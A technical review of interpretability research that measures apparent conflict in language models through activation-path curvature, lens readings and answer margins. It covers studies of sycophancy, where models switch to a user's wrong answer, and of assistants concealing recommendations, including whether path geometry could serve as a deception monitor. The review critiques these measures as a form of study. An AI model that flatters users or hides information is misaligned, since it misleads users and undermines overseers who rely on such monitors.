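Manson uses the formula for the curvature of a smooth curve. It needs a velocity v and an acceleration a, which for three successive points x₁, x₂ and x₃ one layer apart are

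v = (x₃ − x₁)/2 and a = x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁.

The curvature at the middle point is then

κ = √( |a|²|v|² − (a · v)² ) / |v|³.

The numerator includes only the component of acceleration perpendicular to the velocity, so speeding up or slowing down along a straight line adds nothing to it.

Manson calculates lengths and inner products from each step's effect on the logits rather than from the raw coordinates. If U is the unembedding matrix, the length of a step v is the ordinary length of Uv, the list of changes it makes to all the logits. The metric is therefore G = UᵀU. This connects distances to the model's output, and rotating the coordinates does not change them.

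However, the metric counts changes in every token's logit, and "helium" and "hydrogen" are only two of many thousands. A path can bend sharply because the probabilities of punctuation marks are changing. The metric also counts some changes that don't affect the output probabilities. For example, a step that adds 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same but still has a nonzero length.

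More seriously, the formula can miss a complete reversal. Suppose a path runs along a single line through the positions 0, −1 and 2. It steps back by 1 and then forward by 3, so the turning angle is 180 degrees. The velocity is 1 and the acceleration is 4, both along the line. The acceleration therefore has no component at right angles to the velocity, and the curvature is 0. If positions below zero are nearer the competitor, this path moves toward the competitor and then turns back, which is the pattern we hoped to detect.

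Real paths never lie exactly on a line, but their curvature can still be low when they reverse. Moving the middle point 0.1 to the side raises the curvature of this path only to 0.2. If the last point is then 0.1 instead of 2, so that the path ends almost where it began, the curvature is 80. Both paths reverse almost completely, but their curvatures differ 400-fold because the velocity, which depends on the distance between the first and last points, is much smaller in the second path.

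Step length affects the result even for gentle turns. If two steps have the same length s and the path turns by an angle t between them, |v| is s cos(t/2) and |a| is 2s sin(t/2). The two are at right angles, so the formula reduces to |a|/|v|², which is

κ = 2 sin(t/2) / (s cos²(t/2)).

| Turning angle | Steps of length 1 | Steps of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 120° | 6.93 | 0.69 |

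At the same turning angles, making the steps ten times as long cuts the curvature to a tenth. A 120-degree turn with long steps can have about half the curvature of a 60-degree turn with short ones. Similarly, a wide bend in a motorway is less curved than a street corner even if both turn through the same angle. A difference in curvature between two prompts could therefore come entirely from how far the vector moves in each layer.

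Manson's results appear to show this effect. Across prompts, curvature and step length (Manson's "salience") had a correlation of −0.56 in Gemma and −0.89 in LLaMA. The curvature formula has step length in its denominator, so it would produce a negative correlation even without the explanation Manson suggests, which is that the model may divide a limited capacity between distance and turning. Average curvature was also about 2,000 times lower in Gemma than in LLaMA, while changes in step length between prompts were hundreds of times larger in Gemma. The description of Gemma's paths as "shallow" may therefore reflect the size of its vectors more than how it processes a prompt.

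The researchers also calculated turning angles, which had little correlation with curvature (−0.28 in Gemma and −0.01 in LLaMA). A statement that a model's path "bends more" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

When steps differ in length, Manson's general formulas also require a choice of how to measure each point's position along the path, either by the layer's index or by the distance covered so far. For a step of length 1 followed by a right-angled turn and a step of length 3, the curvature is 0.76 using the index and 1.01 using the distance. A study that doesn't state which it used can't be reproduced exactly.

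*Curved Inference II* combines the two quantities in a "semantic surface area", the sum over all points of

step length + γ × curvature,

where γ is a weight that the researcher chooses. If every vector becomes ten times longer, the step lengths grow tenfold and the curvatures shrink tenfold. With γ at 1, a 60-degree turn contributes 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 for steps of length 1 and 10 + 0.13 = 10.13 for steps of length 10. In the second case the sum is almost entirely distance. For a model with steps as long as Gemma's, a difference in surface area would say practically nothing about bending unless γ were enormous. Reporting step length and turning angle separately avoids the difficulty.

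### How much a path turns by chance

We should expect a turning angle of about 120 degrees when the steps join unrelated points, even though it looks like a sharp change of direction. Take three independent random points, A, B and C, in a space with very many dimensions, each with a squared length of 1. The steps B − A and C − B each have a squared length of about 2. Their dot product is about −1, because B appears in one step with a plus sign and in the other with a minus sign, and the remaining terms nearly vanish. The cosine of the turning angle is therefore about −1/2, which gives an angle of about 120 degrees.

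Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derive a more general rule for their work on brain scans:

average angle = arccos[ (φ − 1)/2 ].

Here φ is the share of each point that carries over to the next. If nothing carries over, φ is 0 and the angle is 120 degrees. If everything carries over and each step adds random noise, φ is 1, the path is a random walk, and the angle is 90 degrees.

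The two kinds of activation path have different chance levels. On a layer path, each layer adds to a running total, and random additions would give an average angle of 90 degrees. On a token path, successive vectors belong to different words, and unrelated vectors would give an average of 120 degrees. An average of 100 degrees would therefore be above chance on a layer path but below chance on a token path. King and colleagues note that token paths in early layers turn at close to the chance level.

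In real text the points are neither independent nor perfectly regular. Suppose the model's state moves steadily in one direction from token to token, and each word adds its own offset, unrelated to those of its neighbours. If the offset is as long as the steady step, the path turns by about 90 degrees at every token, even though the underlying movement is straight. If it is twice as long, the turns are about 109 degrees. A prompt with more varied vocabulary could therefore produce a more sharply turning path without any conflict.

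Xu and colleagues found that noise in brain scans distorts directly measured angles in a similar way, so they developed an indirect estimate. Forward passes have no measurement noise, so researchers can measure the angle directly, but they still have to account for variation that comes from the words.

Random angles also vary much less in high dimensions than in two. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600 dimensions. If steps spread evenly over all of them, the angle between two random steps has a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees, so a difference of a few degrees looks large. Chance differences are larger if a model's activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the baseline should come from the model's own activations.

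*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared the layer paths of words with 1,000 synthetic paths per word, built from random unit vectors, and found marked differences. Hosseini and Fedorenko used an untrained copy of their model, in which the angles showed no systematic change from layer to layer. These comparisons establish that training gives the paths a structure, but they don't show how far a path should bend when the model has an easy choice. Only a matched prompt without the conflict can show that. Manson, who did not test scrambled prompts, synonyms or random weights, acknowledges that the study can't determine what counts as high or low curvature.

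### Bending is not deviation toward a competitor

We can compare the measures on two short paths along the line between helium and hydrogen, where positive numbers favour helium. One path goes from 0 to −1 and then to 2, so it favours hydrogen first and then helium. The other goes from 0 to 3 and then back to 2, so it favours helium from the first step, though slightly less after the second.

| Measure | 0, −1, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
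|---|---|---|
| Change-of-mind score | 1 | 0 |
| Turning angle | 180° | 180° |
| Geometric curvature | 0 | 0 |
| Path length divided by chord | 2 | 2 |

Only the change-of-mind score distinguishes them. Turning angle, curvature and the chord ratio describe the shape of a path, and their formulas don't include the competitor. If the researcher decides that neon was the relevant competitor, the margins change but the bend of the path doesn't. The answer margin and the scores based on it therefore correspond to the hand's deviation toward a wrong answer, while the other three measures correspond only to its deviation from a straight line.

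In refusal cases, the opposing replies may begin with the same word, but a linear probe can supply the missing direction. The researcher trains the probe to separate compliance from refusal and uses its score at each layer or token in place of the margin. The change-of-mind score and the time to decision then work as before, though both are open to doubts about what the probe has learned.

Measures of bending may be useful for the narrower task of finding unusual cases when the competing response isn't known in advance. A researcher who finds a sharp turn this way would still have to identify a competing response and check whether the path turned toward it.

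## Competition between two answers across layers

If a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one inside a model, the answer margin should dip below zero partway through the layers, or at least take longer to settle. Hu and colleagues looked for both signs in 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and compared the results with human data. They also tested two image models.

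### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The questions came from six domains. In five of them, the researchers could compare questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't.

| Domain | Example | Items with / without a tempting wrong answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, typed from memory | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | 42 / 20 | 56 |
| Capitals, choice of two | The same | 42 / 20 | 41 |
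| Animals | Whale: mammal, not fish | 6 / 13 | 108 |
| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman, not man | 40 / 40 | None |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | 48 / 144 | Data from an earlier study |
| Distorted photographs | Chair, dog and 14 other categories | No paired wrong answers | Data from an earlier study |

The people who answered the questions about capitals saw only the 42 tempting items. When they typed from memory, the software logged every keystroke, including backspaces. The animal data are mouse paths from 108 people. Half had to click on a category, and the other half only had to move the cursor onto it.

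For the animals, the researchers gave the models the prompt "A whale is a type of" and compared the probabilities of "mammal" and "fish" at every layer. Neither word is in the prompt, so a higher probability for "fish" can't come from copying. The choice-of-two prompts had to name both cities, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the names.

Time to decision was generally later and the change-of-mind score generally higher for the tempting items. In the task of recalling capitals, the mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, behaved much as the theory predicts. On average it favoured the tempting city in the middle layers and the real capital later on. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. When the wrong city was not tempting, all three favoured the capital across the layers.

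Mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores overall, partly because of how the score is calculated. If the wrong answer still leads at the last layer, Hu and colleagues count only the part of its peak lead that it has lost by then. A small model that favours Chicago from start to finish therefore scores close to zero, as does a large model that never favours it. But mid-sized models also scored higher on items without a tempting answer, so some of their reversals need another explanation.

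The time-to-decision result needs similar caution, because a model that never comes to favour the right answer gets the latest possible decision time. Tempting items probably produce more errors, and each error raises the average even if the model was never undecided.

Gender and syllogisms were exceptions. Tempting items in these domains did not produce higher change-of-mind scores, although the models still tended to settle on the right answer later. A delay without a lead for the wrong answer could be plain indecision, which is also the issue in the dispute over hand paths that bend without entering the competitor's half of the screen. The clearest reversals came from questions about facts, but gender and syllogisms are the domains most like a conflict between a prompt and something the model has learned. "Somebody's grandmother" contradicts a stereotype about carpenters, and answering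 a syllogism requires the model to set aside what it knows about the world.

### Predicting human behaviour from the layers

Hu and colleagues then asked whether a model's path through its layers helps predict how people respond. They first used a regression to predict a human measure, such as response time or the curve area of a mouse path, from four properties of the model's final layer: its entropy, the rank and log-probability of the right answer, and the final margin. They then added one measure of the path, such as the change-of-mind score, and computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well the two regressions explain the data, with a penalty for the extra term.

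Many of the added measures improved predictions of both people's accuracy and signs of effort such as response time. They also did so when the baseline used the middle layer instead of the last one. The layers evidently hold some information about what people find difficult that the final probabilities lack. But for many other combinations of model, path measure and human measure, the path measure was almost unrelated to the human one. Larger models were not always better, and in the animal task, the only one with mouse paths, they predicted people less well.

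The gain for the animals is also less secure than the number of participants suggests. The baseline regression includes the four final-layer properties and all their interactions, which can mean 16 coefficients for only 19 animals. Each property has one value per animal, so these coefficients can fit most of the differences between animals before the researchers add anything else. Adding 19 random numbers, one per animal, would then explain about a third of the remaining differences on average. The regression gives each person a separate baseline but doesn't do the same for each animal, so a quirk of two or three animals could look like a general pattern. The 42 capitals allow a better test.

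All 18 language models were base models. Hu and colleagues chose them because later training can move probability onto tokens unrelated to the answer. That is a sensible choice for comparing models with people, but it means these experiments don't test values instilled by later training.

### Whether an early lead is a preference

A model's top-ranked token routinely changes between layers, even when the prompt has no tempting wrong answer, so Chicago's lead over Springfield at layer 15 may not mean that the model first leaned toward the wrong answer and then corrected itself. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had four models continue Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens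 in English text, compared with only 33 percent of the final predictions. About 80 percent of those common first guesses changed by the last layer.

Across the models, roughly 60 to 80 percent of early top guesses later changed. The first layers have gathered little information about the passage, so their best guess is a very common word, and replacing it is not a sign of conflict. A reversal is therefore evidence of competition only if the named competitor leads by more than it does after a matched prompt that gives it no support.

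Gupta and colleagues found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two steps. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rise to the top of the ranking, and in the second half the model chooses among them. They confirmed this by copying activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a late one.

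Between those two steps, the readings can lean toward one option regardless of the question. Pythia's top choice kept switching, but leaned somewhat toward A in the middle layers. In the task with "positive" and "negative", the model on average favoured "positive" up to the last layer, so every negative film review would seem to involve a switch from "positive" to "negative". Such leans can also appear in the output. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a 93 percent bias toward option A in Gemma 2 27B, and therefore presents each question with the answers in both orders.

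A fixed bias toward familiar city names could explain part of the results on capitals. In the tempting items, the wrong answer is always the largest city, whose name probably also appears more often in text, while in an item such as France the right answer is the more familiar name. If the readings in some layers favour familiar names after any prompt, the tempting items will show reversals and the others won't. The gender items don't have this problem, because "woman" and "man" are each the right answer for some items in both conditions, so a bias toward either word should largely cancel out. The change-of-mind effect was missing from the gender items, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to measure the margin between Chicago and Springfield after an unrelated prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and subtract it from the margin after the original prompt.

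The length of an answer also affects the layer at which it becomes top-ranked. Gupta and colleagues found that one-token facts first ranked top around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. For facts that take several tokens, the first token did not rank top until about layer 25 in either model. If a capital's name takes three tokens and the big city's name takes one, the capital may rank top later for that reason alone.

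### What each lens reads

The reliability of an early reading also depends on the lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the logit lens by averaging its readings over a large sample of text. If the lens is unbiased, a word such as "fish" should have the same average probability at layer 10 as in the final output, even though the two differ on individual sentences. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits.

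Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't treat a sequence of logit-lens readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational person who expected to raise an estimate tomorrow would raise it today, but anyone who knows the logit lens's bias can predict which way its readings will move. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top reading in more than half the layers was also often just the input token.

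The tuned lens removes most of this bias. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on its readings tend to influence the model's output strongly, so the lens draws on information that the model uses. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. Researchers studying trained values can therefore use one lens on a model before and after assistant training.

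A tuned lens predicts the model's final output from the vector at a given layer, so it can favour Springfield as soon as that vector contains enough information to predict the name, even if the model has not yet retrieved it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It prefers the logit lens because the aim is to find how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what the layer's state would become after further processing.

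Neither lens measures a preference in the everyday sense. In the first few layers, a logit-lens margin means very little, and a tuned-lens margin may reflect only how common the two words are. Readings from later layers are more reliable because less processing remains before the output. Hu and colleagues repeated part of their work with the tuned lens where one was available, and its measures predicted human behaviour about equally well. This result is stronger evidence for the regressions than for any particular dip in a margin.

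### When a user suggests the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to study sycophancy. Seven models of similar size answered MMLU questions after a user backed a randomly chosen wrong option. The models gave the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

Much of that figure may not reflect abandoned knowledge. Unlike Vennemeyer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also counted questions that the model couldn't answer. Three of the seven models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) also lack the "Instruct" label that usually marks training to follow instructions. When the user claimed to be a beginner, those three agreed 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for the four instruction-tuned models. Falcon agreed on 91 percent of questions and got fewer than 3 percent right, so it was probably repeating the letter in the prompt.

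The study's layer analysis focuses on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both instruction-tuned. At each layer, Wang and colleagues rescaled the logits of the four options so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out, with or without the user's opinion. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead without the opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead with it.

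The curves show that with the user's opinion in the prompt, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. In terms of the mouse task, the average path goes up the middle and then turns toward the user's answer, without first heading for the truth. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that opinion cues "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences". Elsewhere, though, they describe an override of learned knowledge, and the study's title, *When Truth Is Overridden*, suggests that the model first settles on the truth and then gives it up.

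Chen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In a model with 32 layers, they copied activations from a run without an opinion into a run with one, layer by layer. The copied activations began to change the answer from about layer 12. When they instead copied activations from a run in which only the answer letters were swapped, the effect began at layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve the letter of its answer. The opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model has an answer for it to override. Two different groups of attention heads produce most of these effects, one before layer 17 and one from that layer on.

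Pandey looked for a late override, in which the model favours the correct answer in its middle layers and then switches to the user's wrong one. At each layer, Pandey measured how far the model's eventual answer led the opposite answer, and compared prompts where the model agreed with a mistaken user to prompts where it disagreed. If there were a late override, the eventual answer should trail in the middle layers on prompts where the model agreed, so the gap between the two sets should be widest there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap kept growing until the last layer, with no sign of an override.

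*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes models that miscount the letters in a word because the right number is present in earlier layers but suppressed by later ones. No user is pressing for a wrong count in that task, and no value is at stake, so even a late override would not show that values were involved.

Wang and colleagues' curves don't rule out overrides in individual cases. Llama agreed with the user on roughly half the questions, so averaging over all of them mixes cases where it gave in with cases where it didn't. The correct answer might have led clearly on some questions and never on others. The rescaling also hides how strong a preference is. Logits of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same four scores as logits of 1, 4, 7 and 10, although the first set is close to a tie and the second has a decisive lead. Unrescaled logit margins for each question, grouped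 by the model's final answer, would be more informative.

### A patch at the last layer

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to show that the internal changes cause sycophancy. At the layer where the runs with and without the user's opinion differed most, they copied Llama's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, which cut agreement with the user by a reported 36 percent. Copying in the other direction raised agreement in the run without the opinion to 47 percent.

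For Llama, the patch was applied at layer 32. (The paper gives the peak difference as layer 23 in one passage and layer 32 in another.) Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain after the patch, and replacing the vector there practically replaces the answer. If the plain run was about to output C, its last vector will produce C in any run it is patched into. The patched run seems to have taken its answers from the other run. The 47 percent figure fits this reading, since Llama agreed with users 46 to 49 percent of the time when they stated an opinion and a level of expertise in the prompt.

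The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where sycophancy arises. After a patch at layer 12 or layer 17, the rest of the network can still respond, so a changed answer indicates something about what the patched layer contributes. Chen and colleagues' layer-by-layer patching is better evidence for this reason, and it places the start of the user's influence well before the layers where Wang and colleagues saw the answers separate.

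Locating the cause exactly would not settle what kind of conflict this is. If a user's opinion registers at layer 12 and changes what the model retrieves at layer 17, the model could be trying to please the user, but the result fits equally well with Shapira and colleagues' view that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence.

### Margins during written reasoning

The results so far come from answers that the model gives immediately. If the model reasons in writing first, researchers can measure the margin repeatedly as the text grows. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, made with a tuned lens trained for each model. The questions included 3,096 with a right answer and 3,076 without one, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Either the user ("I think the answer is") or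 "a Stanford professor" suggested a wrong or opposing answer. The margin compares the answer the model gave without any suggestion, whether or not it was right, with the one it gave under the suggestion.

Before the model had written anything, the layer curves resembled those of Wang and colleagues. Without a suggestion, Qwen's margin stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose steeply. With a suggestion, the margin at the last layer favored the suggested answer. An instruction to think step by step moved the margin back toward the original answer, even before the model had written any reasoning.

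Feng and colleagues then cut each written argument into ten equal parts. After each part they added "Therefore, the best answer is (" and read the margin for the next token. This reveals which answer the model would give if it had to stop there. They sorted the cases by whether the model followed the suggestion when it answered directly and whether it did so after reasoning. Added together, the three models produced these totals:

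| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Cases | Average margin during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows suggestion | Follows suggestion | 4,455 | Moves further toward the suggestion |
| Follows suggestion | Keeps original answer | 5,398 | Moves from the suggestion to the original answer |
| Keeps original answer | Follows suggestion | 985 | Moves from the original answer to the suggestion |
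| Keeps original answer | Keeps original answer | 10,202 | Stays with the original answer |

In these three models, reasoning rescued the original answer more than five times as often as it undermined it. But reasoning doesn't help every model. Among questions it had answered correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the user's wrong answer on 8 percent without reasoning and 17 percent with it.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the margins drift in one direction, and conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. The conclusion is reasonable, since the same prompt can lead to a different answer after the model has reasoned. The steady drift is less informative, because the researchers grouped the cases by their first and last answers. A group that starts with the suggestion and ends with the original answer has to move from one to the other.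 A smooth average also doesn't mean that individual cases change smoothly. If the margin jumps from −2 to 2 in each of ten cases, and each jump falls in a different tenth of the text, the average climbs in even steps even though each case changed in a single jump.

When a model followed the suggestion on a question with a right answer, the most common flaw in its reasoning was inconsistency. The text supported another answer, or none, and the conclusion then switched to the suggested one. If the margin in such a case favours the original answer for nine tenths of the argument and flips at the end, that would be much closer to a true override than anything in the layer curves. The averages can't show how often this happens, so examining single cases might be revealing.

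A margin between two answers also misses some changes in a model's answer. Llama moved to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, in 31 to 37 percent of cases with reasoning and 4 to 5 percent without it.

The text rarely records the correction. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the cases in which reasoning restored the original answer. Most often the reasoning included no mention of the suggestion and no extra discussion of the suggested option. Open disagreement was more common when the suggestion came from the professor. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning could explain the usual lack of comment without a hidden struggle. A model that works through a calculation from the beginning has no need to mention the user's guess. Each correct line it writes makes the right answer more likely to follow, which would shift the margin.

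*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) suggests that a model has to suppress what it knows in order to agree with a mistaken user, and that the suppression leaves a trace in the activations. Its researchers used probes on four reasoning models to pick out the sentences that commit an argument to an answer. The probes recognised sentences that led to agreement with a mistaken user more easily than sentences that led to the right answer, by 3 to 6 percentage points in three of the models and by 13.5 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Another explanation is that sentences that give in to a user might be more alike, which would also make them easier to recognise. If suppression is the cause, the difference should be larger when the model was more confident of the right answer, because a model with no firm answer has nothing to suppress. Testing for this could separate the two explanations.

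## The bend of the whole activation path

Researchers can measure how a path bends without naming the competing answers, so they could apply these measures to a flattering or evasive reply that has no single obvious alternative. Experiments have found differences in how paths bend, but most seem to reflect wording, difficulty or uncertainty more than conflict.

### Emotional and moral rewordings

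Manson's first study used 20 neutral sentences from seven domains, including emotional, moral and logical ones. Each sentence also had four reworded versions (moderately positive, strongly positive, moderately negative and strongly negative), which made 100 prompts. In one set, the neutral sentence advised practising a presentation "repeatedly", and the reworded versions replaced that word with "eagerly", "passionately", "nervously" or "desperately". Manson ran every prompt through two small models, LLaMA3.2-3b and Gemma3-1b, and calculated the geometric curvature of each token's path through the layers.

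| Wording | Mean curvature, LLaMA | Mean curvature, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0743 | 0.0000372 |
| Moderately positive | 0.0745 | 0.0000372 |
| Strongly positive | 0.0748 | 0.0000370 |
| Moderately negative | 0.0745 | 0.0000366 |
| Strongly negative | 0.0750 | 0.0000377 |

In LLaMA, all four rewordings raised the average, and strong wording raised it more than moderate wording. But the largest increase, from 0.0743 to 0.0750, was less than one percent. In Gemma, one rewording raised the average, one left it unchanged and two lowered it.

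The significance tests use a different quantity, the absolute change in curvature at each token and layer. For strongly positive wording in LLaMA, the mean absolute change was 0.0085, or about 11 percent of the neutral average, although average curvature rose by only 0.0005. The new word evidently made the path bend more in some places and less in others, and the changes nearly cancelled. Almost any replacement word would produce a positive absolute change, so Manson tested whether strong wording changed curvature more than moderate wording did. Of the four comparisons (positive and negative wording in two models), only positive wording in LLaMA gave a significant result, with p = 0.006. The other p values ranged from 0.127 to 0.366.

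That one result survives a correction for four comparisons, but it may reflect a change in how far the vector moved rather than in how much its path bent. The study ran the same four comparisons on step length, and again only positive wording in LLaMA gave a significant result. This measure of curvature also depends on step length, and the two correlated at −0.89 in LLaMA. Repeating the four comparisons with turning angles would help to separate bending from distance.

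Manson also points out that the curvature of a reworded sentence hardly differs from that of the neutral one until the reworded part begins. Any rewording, even replacing "repeatedly" with "frequently", would produce this pattern, because attention never carries information back to earlier tokens. The pattern is therefore not evidence that the emotional word causes the bend. The study had no synonym swaps to show how much such a replacement would change the curvature.

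The location of the bends is another reason for doubt. Curvature in LLaMA peaked at around layer 3 of 28 for both neutral and reworded prompts. In Chen and colleagues' patching experiment, a user's opinion began to change the answer only at about layer 12 of 32. A peak at layer 3 is probably too early to reflect a choice between answers, though smaller bends in later layers might. Steps tend to be longer in later layers, which lowers the curvature there.

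Most importantly, the prompts don't create a conflict. Advice to practise a speech desperately doesn't ask the model for anything that opposes its values, and the model did not have to answer. Manson acknowledges that the study had no behavioural check. The tests comparing strong and moderate wording also pool all seven domains, so they give no separate result for the moral prompts. Manson's two clearest examples of the effect of stronger wording in LLaMA are prompts from the perspective and logical domains.

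### Reasoning problems also bend the path

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) used some of the controls that the first Curved Inference study lacked. They gave three small models 150 short prompts in five families, averaged each prompt's token vectors at every layer and measured the turning angles of the resulting path. The average angles were 41 to 48 degrees for analogies and multi-step reasoning problems, and 15 to 18 degrees for simple variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". The difference disappeared in untrained copies of the models and when the researchers shuffled the layers.

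These controls show that the difference depends on what the models learned and on the order of their layers. They can't show that reasoning causes the difference, because the families also differ in other ways. For example, the researchers used the vector of one token for some single-word targets instead of an average over the prompt, and averaging could itself change the angles.

If reasoning bends the path, a request to state a falsehood could bend it without any conflict, because the model has more to work out than when it is asked for the truth. The students who lied on cue likewise had to work out the true answer first. A suitable control would be a question that takes as much work but has no tempting rival answer.

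Pandey and colleagues also report a "bifurcation" for ambiguous words such as "bank". The word's paths in two different sentences separate through the layers, by a factor of up to 5.6 at the last layer. Because each path comes from a different prompt, the separation doesn't show a model choosing between two meanings, although the term suggests it. It also isn't evidence of curvature, since two straight paths can move apart.

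### Disclosure and concealment

Manson's second study, *Curved Inference II*, comes closer to a conflict over honesty. In its conversations, an assistant has already made a recommendation, and the user asks whether the assistant should disclose it. The user's question stays the same, but the assistant's earlier messages come in five versions, labelled honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive and malicious. Each version contains private "Thought:" lines, which range from ethical disclosure to actively hiding the recommendation. LLaMA and Gemma each generated 100 answers to each version.

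Three other language models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini) then labelled each answer as low, medium or high in transparency, and as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Their agreement was weak to moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.31 and 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Manson analysed the majority labels first, and then only the answers for which all three models agreed on both labels (201 for LLaMA and 293 for Gemma).

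The study's score for each answer is the "semantic surface area", which adds up step length and curvature along the path. These are LLaMA's average scores for the answers with unanimous labels, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Assistant's earlier messages | Low transparency | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,418 (21) | 3,056 (4) | 2,490 (9) |
| Strategic | 1,269 (33) | 5,299 (2) | 2,235 (4) |
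| Deceptive | 1,276 (40) | 2,971 (5) | 2,396 (2) |
| Malicious | 1,220 (39) | 4,228 (2) | 2,400 (9) |

Open answers scored higher than secretive ones, and explanatory answers scored higher than evasive ones in both models. This fits poorly with the study's theory that deception makes the path more complex. A monitor built on these results would have to treat an unusually low score as the warning sign.

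Partial disclosure, the medium column, had the highest average in every row, which gives some support to the idea that the model was divided between telling and hiding. But the column contains only 13 answers, and two of its averages come from two answers each. The averages may also be high simply because answers that half disclose something and then qualify it are long.

Length could explain the other differences too. If every token adds 20 to the score, an evasive answer of 65 tokens scores 1,300 and an explanation of 120 tokens scores 2,400, even though each token's path bends and moves the same amount in both. In the table, the averages for high transparency are 1.8 to 2 times those for low transparency. If open answers were about twice as long, length would account for the whole difference.

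It isn't clear whether the study controlled for response length. Manson writes in the limitations that the score was normalised by length, but the formula is a plain sum, and Manson doesn't report how long the answers were.

The reported correlations suggest that answer length still influenced at least some of the figures, though this evidence is indirect because the two studies sampled the path differently. The score correlated above 0.99 with both its step-length part and its curvature part, so those two parts must correlate above 0.96 with each other. In the first study, step length and curvature correlated negatively in both models. Summing over tokens would explain the change of sign, because a longer answer has more total step length and more total curvature. With averages per token, we would expect the correlation to stay negative.

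LLaMA's differences are too large to be chance, whatever their cause. Gemma's are less certain. Manson emphasizes Gemma's answers after the honest messages, where the majority labels showed no difference in score (p = 0.555) but the unanimous labels did (p = 0.048). Manson presents this as proof that noisy labels can hide a real signal, but the second comparison is between 60 low-transparency answers and only three medium-transparency ones. Manson also counts 20 primary tests and doesn't correct for their number, so about one should fall below 0.05 by chance alone. And if 60 of 63 answers were evasive even after the honest messages, those messages did little to make Gemma honest.

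Even with perfect labels and equal lengths, the score would describe text that the model has already written. An evasive answer uses different words from an explanation, so its path differs too. A sign of conflict before the answer would have to come from the prompt, for example from the layer path of its last token. All 100 answers to one version share that path because they begin from the same prompt. Its curvature could therefore distinguish the five versions of the conversation, but not the honest answers from the evasive ones within a version.

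### Temporal straightening

The best evidence that bends affect a model's output comes from token paths. The idea began in vision research. According to King and colleagues, Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that the human visual system represents the frames of a video along a straighter path than the raw images follow. Hosseini and Fedorenko applied the idea to language models in 2023 and found that token paths become straighter from the early layers toward the middle ones, especially for predictable text. Researchers call this temporal straightening.

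King and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether bends in the token path are related to a model's uncertainty. They ran GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on long narrative passages and 5,815 shorter sentences. At each token, they compared the average of the three most recent turning angles with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction.

Sharper bends were associated with higher entropy, mainly in the middle layers, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most roughly 2 percent of the variation in entropy. The relationship was consistent across models and datasets, and in the straightest layers curvature predicted entropy better than step length did. In Pythia, the relationship was very weak at the start of training and grew sharply after about 0.7 percent of training, when the paths also began to straighten.

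A correlation this weak would be of little use for judging a single reply. It also doesn't show that bends cause uncertainty, so the researchers changed the paths directly. They pushed the vector of one token in a middle layer a short way, one fifth of the distance to the next token's vector, and let the rest of the model run. They tried 300 pushes per token and recorded how curvature and entropy changed. There were five types of push, which differed only in the directions they could take:

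| Directions allowed | Did entropy reliably follow curvature? |
|---|---|
| Any direction in the full space | No |
| Directions in a random plane | No |
| The two main directions in which activations vary across texts | No |
| The two main directions of this text's own steps | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, most strongly |

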